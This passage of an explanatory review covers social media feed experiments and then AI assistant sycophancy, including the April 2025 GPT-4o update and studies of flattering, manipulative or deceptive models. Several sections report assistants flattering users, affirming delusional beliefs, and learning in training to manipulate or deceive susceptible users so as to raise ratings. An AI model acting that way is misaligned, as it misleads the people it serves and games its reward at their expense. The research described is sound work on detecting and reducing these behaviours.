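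The feeds may also have needed more work. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the team had no real cycle of user testing. One feed, Challenging Stereotypes, broke down around 12 January, in the middle of the final survey, and served people posts more than three days old.

Meanwhile, wellbeing hardly changed on the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting.

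### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler change that most people would expect to help. An extension hid toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms for six weeks. It hid anything that Perspective predicted at least a third of people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

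The researchers assigned 60% of participants to a toxicity filter. Another 20% had posts hidden at random, at about the same rate as the filter hid them, and the remaining 20% had nothing hidden. The filter cut toxic content from nearly 8% of what people saw to almost nothing.

After six weeks, the filter had raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either, which was 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control groups. For comparison, the working paper cites a trial in which a mindfulness app improved a similar index by 0.46 SD in four weeks, about three times the size of the filter's harm.

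Some people had posts hidden at random, to test whether gaps in a feed are unsettling whatever was in them. People with the toxicity filter had symptoms 0.20 SD worse than this group, which suggests that gaps alone don't explain the filter's effect. The comparison between random hiding and no hiding is weaker evidence. It showed no detectable effect on symptoms, but the plausible range runs from a 0.24 SD improvement to a 0.08 SD worsening.

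Why would a politer feed make someone more anxious? Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed company along with the hostility. If a cousin is furious about a local election, the angry post still tells someone what the cousin cares about, and a feed without it can seem emptier. Several results fit this explanation:

- Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on any of the possible causes they measured.
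- The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances rather than pages and public figures.
- Symptoms worsened by 0.17 SD among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD among heavy X users, but by only 0.01 SD among heavy users of Reddit, where people gather around topics.
- Democrats and Republicans were affected much more than independents, and most of the toxic political posts with a clear side supported the reader's own party.

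The loneliness figure comes from only about 170 people. A looser estimate that includes more participants is 0.21 SD. Depression can also make people feel lonely, so the survey can't show which came first. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to have more acquaintances in their feeds or to support a party, so the differences between these groups may have other causes.

The main result held up under more checks than is usual for a study of this size. It was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025. It was also similar among people recruited from a survey panel and from social media adverts. The filter didn't make people more likely to drop out or switch to their phones. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher at twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

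The sample is still small and unusual. The main analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, all of whom used social media on a desktop computer and agreed to install an extension. The experiment also measured only the effects on readers. Hateful posts harm the people they target and can lead to violence offline, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating.

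The filter probably isn't good for business either. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent there and the number of adverts they saw. People moved some of that time to other platforms, but their own posts also became less toxic.

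### Leaving altogether

People feel better when they leave Facebook or Instagram, even if toxic posts provide company. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran two large randomized experiments before the 2020 American election. Some people deactivated their account for six weeks, and the control group for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the gains seemed to come mostly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram.

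In an earlier experiment, described by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). These gains are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the middle of the population past about 2 people in every 100.

The results are compatible because leaving Facebook removes every part of it at once. Someone who deactivates their account loses the arguments, the sense of company, the envy of other people's holidays and the hour of scrolling before bed, and gains time for other things. The benefit of leaving is the net effect of all these changes, so removing any one part of Facebook might not help, even the part that looks worst.

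### What can a null result show?

An experiment that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that the effect is zero. How much it has shown depends on the size of effect it could have detected. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in SD. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of crossing that threshold if the effect is real. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD takes about 700 people per group, and detecting 0.06 SD, the gain from leaving Facebook, takes about 4,400. Detecting 0.3 SD takes only about 175, which is why *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment that paid people to stop using AI, could aim to detect an effect of that size with 625 participants.

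The relevant sample size is the number of people who answered the final survey, which is often far below the headline figure. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 people answered it. If people dropped out at the same rate in every group, about 1,070 of those respondents were in the control group and 2,670 were across the five rankings. The toxicity experiment had roughly 270 people without the filter and 400 with it.

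Both experiments also surveyed people at the start. Some people are always more cheerful than others, and comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes much of this variation, which makes effects easier to detect. The table shows the smallest effect each study had an 80% chance of detecting, both with a simple comparison (calculated from the group sizes) and with the actual analysis (calculated from the published margins of error).

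| Experiment | Final answers | Simple comparison | Actual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 3,739 | 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Toxicity hiding | 664 | 0.22 SD | 0.14 SD |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge made its estimates more precise by including a survey that 5,700 people answered just before the election. Some of them had used their new feeds for only a few weeks, so its wellbeing estimate combines effects after short exposure with effects after the three to four months that most people had by the final survey.

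The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from −0.040 to +0.034 SD, so on average the five rankings did not improve people's wellbeing as much as leaving Facebook did. The intervals for individual rankings are wider, and the one for *Challenging Stereotypes* extends to about +0.07 SD, so that ranking could still match the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook.

The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If it covered half of someone's social media use, applying the same ranking everywhere might double the effect, and a gain of 0.06 SD would again be possible. A platform-wide change would also affect what people post. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the benefits, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively.

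The WHO-5 also leaves out most of flourishing. It has no items on relationships, meaning or character, and someone can wake up rested and still find their life pointless. The experiment did find a small rise in general trust in others (0.06 SD), and such trust arguably belongs in a fuller measure.

The toxicity experiment did find an effect, but it was close to the smallest the study could reliably detect, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because small studies that report significant effects tend to exaggerate them. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, this study would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it, and could have done so only by overestimating it by 60% or more.

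Null results are even harder to interpret when people don't follow the instructions. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments, with more than 870 participants in total, in which researchers asked some participants to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The limits didn't improve mental health, but the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over them. If keeping to a limit improved wellbeing by 0.06 SD, and half the people managed it while the rest changed nothing, the average effect would be 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 17,400 people per group. These experiments suggest that telling people to cut down doesn't do much good, but they can't show whether people who actually cut down benefit.

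### What should a designer do with these results?

The people who designed these feeds had good reasons for their ideas. Academic judges chose three of the rankings for their scientific interest and practicality, and research on misperceptions and news supported them. Even so, three of the five rankings did not clearly reduce polarization, and *Add News* did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Filtering out abuse, the most intuitive idea, seems to have made readers more anxious. If a company built experts' best guesses into its feed without testing them, some would probably help users, some would harm them and many would have no effect, and the company would not know which had helped.

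Experts can also be right about one outcome and wrong about another. *Add News* produced the largest fall in polarization and the largest decline in people's experience. A company aiming at satisfaction would reject it, while one aiming at social harmony might keep it. These goals don't always conflict, since *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization about as much without clearly worsening people's experience. But a company that measured only polarization would have had no reason to prefer it. A company that measured only engagement could also easily shift people's political opinions without meaning to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction.

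Asking people how they find the product is useful because their answers respond faster than broad measures do. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, questions about people's experience revealed a problem that the wellbeing questionnaire did not. But this approach has limits. In the toxicity experiment, people with the filter were no more likely than those without it to say their social media experience had changed, even though their symptoms had got worse. People may not connect a low mood with posts the filter hid from them.

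There may be gentler ways to deal with toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, putting a warning in front of them with an option to view them anyway, letting people set their own threshold, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures. Moving toxic posts down the feed may also be safer than removing them. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did this using the same family of classifiers, and its effect on wellbeing was close to zero, with a plausible range of about 0.05 SD either way. But the two experiments used different questionnaires, and the WHO-5 might miss a rise in anxiety that a symptom scale would catch.

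The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports that some of its members are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on the social network Bluesky choose feeds like these or make their own. People may well be happier with a feed they picked than with one they were given without notice. But it will be harder to tell whether the feed is helping, because people who seek out a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't. The developers could deal with this by giving the feed immediately to a random half of those who ask for it and asking the rest to wait a few months.

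## What goes wrong when an assistant is trained on user approval?

Changing a recommender's target mostly changes which posts someone sees, but training an assistant on approval changes what it writes. If people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, training will make the assistant agree more often, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests.

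### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to answers they have seen, so a scoring model usually has to predict these ratings for new answers.

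People tend to rate an answer soon after reading it. By then they know whether it was clear and pleasant, but often not whether it will help. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula can try it within seconds, but a person who asked whether to leave a job may need a year to find out whether the advice helped, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

Flattery can be subtle. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

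Even a mild preference for flattering answers can affect what an assistant learns in training. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a friend who forgot their birthday. A frank answer suggests that the friend may have had a bad week and recommends a phone call, while a flattering one praises the person for knowing their own worth. Suppose also that 60 of 100 people who compare the two prefer the flattering answer.

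1. The scoring model learns from the comparisons. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). A 60% preference means that the flattering answer scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.
2. Training pushes the assistant towards higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to how it wrote before. If training runs to its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(score difference ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold.
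3. If the assistant used to give the two answers equally often, it now gives the flattering one about 98% of the time.

The 40 people who preferred the frank answer will now almost never get one. Real training doesn't go quite this far, but it tends to turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose that a month later, 50 of every 100 people who got the frank answer have made up with their friend, compared with 30 of every 100 who got the flattering one. That difference has no effect on the calculation, because nobody collected ratings then.

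### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account, published on 2 May, is more detailed and less certain. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

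OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two reward signals score the answers about the forgotten birthday:

| Answer | Primary signal | Predicted approval | Total, approval weighted 20% | Total, approval weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.725 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall than the frank one once approval has more than about 43% of the weight. The primary signal still ranks the frank answer higher and is as accurate as before, but it has less weight in the overall score.

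Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, with generally good results. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

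The trial with users was a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

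OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified ChatGPT's shift toward flattery. But it has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the new thumbs-up data, so its evidence doesn't show that this data caused the shift, as is often claimed.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models from seven developers side with the user and how this affects people. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 48% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the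 poster in 51% of them. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may be different for current models.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live model over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

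| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

So the answers that made people less willing to apologise also got better ratings. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those given the sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to these judgements. People thought less of an answer when they believed an AI had written it, but the answer influenced them just as much.

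The main weakness is that the live conversations had no neutral comparison. According to their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers did try neutral answers, but people often took them as agreement. They also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The results show that an assistant can change people's judgement, but not that it always made their judgement less accurate.

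### Three weeks of agreement

A later project used a neutral comparison and followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, a second model removed any validating language from the answers.

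After each conversation, people with the sycophantic version felt better than those with the neutral one and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), though they spent as much time with others as before. The researchers' analysis suggests that the chatbot narrowed the gap between how well people felt understood by an AI and by friends and family, which made friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison.

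This is the clearest evidence so far that users' approval after each conversation can conflict with an outcome measured over weeks. The effect is small, though, and it appeared on one of the study's exploratory measures. The researchers also picked topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm. They found no difference between the three versions in people's emotional wellbeing, and the sycophantic version didn't make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one did.

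In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral conversation, a single sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other party to a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ slightly from the ones Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result is a reason to suspect that the disapproving model's criticism produced a good part of the earlier gap.

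Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, for three turns each, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who picked it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half the participants preferred another version, and a single assistant trained on the majority's choice would serve them badly, as in the birthday example.

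### What people rate highly in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025, so it didn't have to steer them towards certain topics as experiments do. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could disempower someone, which they define as leading the person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, a language model read and graded the conversations.

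Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Typically the user sought confirmation of a belief, such as that relatives and officials were conspiring to stalk them, and Claude emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of use.

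The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

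People can mark an answer down for hurting them only if they realize that it did. Those who come to believe something false don't realize this, and most people who adopted false beliefs in these conversations indicated that they still held them rather than expressing regret.

This evidence is observational. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. Nobody can tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and the model that graded the conversations made some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a scoring model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit them, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. This scoring model was trained on data meant to make Claude helpful,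 honest and harmless, which seems to have offset most of the bias in users' ratings without reversing it.

### Loneliness and dependence over a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a joint OpenAI and MIT trial that asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

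People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable people had been at the start. But they didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so a bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain why average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks.

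The comparison between text and voice was closer to a true experiment. At average levels of use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, although the advantage faded among heavy users. Text replies were the most likely to be empathetic (47% of messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one), so a more empathetic reply isn't a reliable sign of a better outcome. However, the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which can bias the comparison because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer.

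Fang and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, though they didn't study thumbs ratings. Those who trusted it more were also more dependent on it at the end of the study. A company that treated trust as a sign of success would have counted these people among its best results.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, an experiment that paid people to stop using AI, partly makes up for the missing comparison group. It compared 306 ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks with 319 who gave them up for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the experiment ended. That group also met more people in person, but their emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't detectably change. The loneliness result is only just statistically significant, participants knew which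 group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%).

Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and over a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. This suggests a problem separate from flattery. Even if every recipe from an assistant deserved its thumbs-up, the person might gradually lose a reason to ring their mother, and ratings of single answers would not capture that loss.

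Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained assistant use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible lasting benefit to wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companion chatbots predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people, although this doesn't establish causation.

### Changing the person who gives the score

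An assistant can earn better ratings by giving better answers or by making the person easier to please. Training strengthens whatever came before a high rating, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. The assistant can therefore learn to make people easier to please without anyone intending it or the assistant planning it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most training methods assume a person's preferences stay fixed. If an assistant can influence those preferences, these methods may reward it for doing so, even in ways the person wouldn't want.

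Suppose two assistants each advise someone for four weeks. One gives careful answers of steady quality. The other flatters its user, who is wary at first but gradually comes to depend on the praise.

| Rating | Careful assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Week 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Week 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Week 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Total | 2.80 | 3.00 |

The flattering answers are no better in week 4 than in week 1, and by the person's original standards they would still score 0.60 each week, or 2.40 in all. Training on the first week alone favours the careful assistant, but training on the total for all four weeks favours the flatterer.

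After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Unlike immediate ratings, later ones can show that advice turned out badly. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also gives the assistant more time to change the person, and lets training reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the period could only partly reduce unwanted influence.

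Another remedy is to choose which of a person's preferences count. An assistant judged by the person's original preferences gets no credit for helping them discover a love of chess, but one judged by their later preferences can get full marks for indoctrinating them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a well-behaved system when preferences can change. Each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was too cautious to be much use.

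In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised their ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Average results from a trial like OpenAI's could easily miss this. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the researchers created the susceptible users themselves, the experiment shows that training can teach models to exploit such people if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

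Later research has come closer to studying real users but hasn't settled the question. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic or the neutral version felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The underlying model didn't change, and the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation, so the people must have changed, though perhaps only by getting better at explaining themselves to a chatbot. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also gave high ratings, as one would expect if the assistant had changed them, but they may have already half-believed those things and enjoyed hearing them confirmed. Neither result shows that a company's training has taught an assistant to change people in order to raise its score.

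### The case for approval

Developers should still consider what users think of the answers. Users know whether the code ran on their machine, whether the letter sounds like them, and whether they asked for sympathy or a solution. Hired raters have to guess, so on these points a user's thumbs-up is better evidence than a rater's ranking.

Most ratings probably track usefulness fairly well. When OpenAI explained what had gone wrong, it still described the thumbs signal as "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. The worrying conversations in the Claude data are concentrated in personal matters and are a minority even there. People can quickly test answers about software, so approval and benefit should seldom diverge by much in that area.

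An assistant can agree with a user without flattering them. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to leave a violent partner should hear that it wasn't. Training an assistant to argue with everyone would lower its sycophancy rate, but the assistant would then tell this person that leaving was wrong.

If users don't decide what counts as a better answer, the developer will. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit community as one of their standards, and they acknowledge that these may reflect the norms of a particular population. Sharma and colleagues criticize training on short-term approval, but they also warn that even a well-meaning assistant may disempower users if it substitutes its own values for theirs. Many people are glad they left a decision to a doctor, a priest or a relative, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might partly reflect a lasting wish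 to defer to someone else.

User feedback also helped to end the GPT-4o episode. The small trial had suggested that people liked the update, but after the full release, feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it decided that the update had failed. Users can object to flattery, but only once they have seen enough of it to notice.

These are good reasons to keep using ratings, but they apply much better to some requests than to others. A developer could give approval more weight when users can check the answer, as with a formula or a translation, and less when the answer judges the user's conduct. Relying only on thumbs-downs wouldn't solve the problem, because users give them to frank answers too.

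A developer could ask a sample of users, a month after they received personal advice, whether they acted on it and whether they are glad they did. The Claude ratings suggest that people report regret once they feel it. To limit the incentive to change people, the developer could keep these survey responses out of training and use them only to decide whether to release or withdraw a version. The survey would still miss people who were misled and never found out, so someone other than the user also has to check the advice against the facts.

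## How do AI developers aim at users' wellbeing, and how is it tested?

The GPT-4o episode made it hard for developers to argue that an assistant need only aim for users' immediate approval. Several now say publicly that they want something better for their users, but they don't all mean the same thing.

Suppose someone tells an assistant in January that they want to learn to program. Late one evening in March, they ask it to write a script that is due the next morning. The assistant could follow any of three standards:

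- **The user's present wish.** It writes the script.
- **Later endorsement.** It does whatever the person will be glad of afterwards, which might mean writing the script and offering to go through it at the weekend.
- **An outside idea of the good.** Its developers have decided that learning is good for people, so it teaches, whatever this person thinks now or later.

The table shows roughly where four companies stand.

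| Developer | Main standard | Closest published measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Present wish, with some prompting to reflect | Graded answers, and a four-week trial with MIT |
| Anthropic | What the user would endorse on reflection | Graded samples of real conversations |
| Google | Present wish, within limits on harm | None in its guidelines for Gemini |
| Meta | The user's own aspirations | None in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter |

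### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks. The company says it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for", meaning whether they got what they wanted at the time. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a long subscription as a sign that ChatGPT helps them. Its final test is: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" This test is humane, but it relies on the judgment of OpenAI's staff rather than that of the user.

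These aims can conflict, because someone who has done what they came for may have less reason to return, like the YouTube viewer who finished learning Spanish. OpenAI acknowledges that less time spent in a product is often a sign that the product worked, but it doesn't say the same about fewer visits. Its statement doesn't include a figure for how often people achieve what they came for.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions. Its published example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who wants to stop because the conversation was useless has no suitable button, so clicks on "This was helpful" would be a poor measure of satisfaction.

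OpenAI describes more fully how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then those of users. For example, if someone requests a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first requiring an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that if its models followed only the instructions that seemed good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

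In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and doing work that people can rely on.

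The new Spec lets a model raise what users might later endorse, but only as something for them to consider. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. A model that privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. In the script example, this probably means writing the script and perhaps mentioning the user's earlier plan to learn.

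OpenAI's revision removed instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI described as retiring guidance on style. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this was a loss and objects that loving humanity isn't a style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that test its models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models, partly because it judged older models by newer rules, and that its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec. These tests can help catch a model that flatters people when told not to. But a model could pass them all and still leave its users lonelier, because the tests cover only the model's behaviour.

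### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic trains Claude with a long document that it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training whose content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to get them to use it or rely on it more. Reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, which is fine unless they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping them find support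 elsewhere.

This is mostly a standard of later endorsement, and it would favour offering the lesson in the script example. But the constitution also looks beyond the user's own judgement to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It counts flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Most users would agree with that list, but Claude has to guess what a particular person would endorse on reflection, usually from a single conversation, and it may guess wrong. The nearest thing to a published measure is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which looked for signs that people were being disempowered. Those conversations are closer to users' lives than invented scenarios are, although the researchers could see only what people typed.

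In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google aims for the app to be "maximally helpful to users" while avoiding output that could cause real harm or offence. This means serving what users want at the moment, within limits, and it doesn't commit Google to any view about how people's lives should go.

Meta's stated aim is the most ambitious of the four. In a July 2025 letter on what he called personal superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would help people reach their goals, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". This aim uses the user's own aspirations as the standard, which in principle is more respectful than a list of approved goods. However, Zuckerberg gives no way in the letter to tell whether anyone has grown. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" also began as an appealing description of what people want from their lives, and became a metric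 that assigned points to comments and shares.

### Expert advisers and expert-written tests

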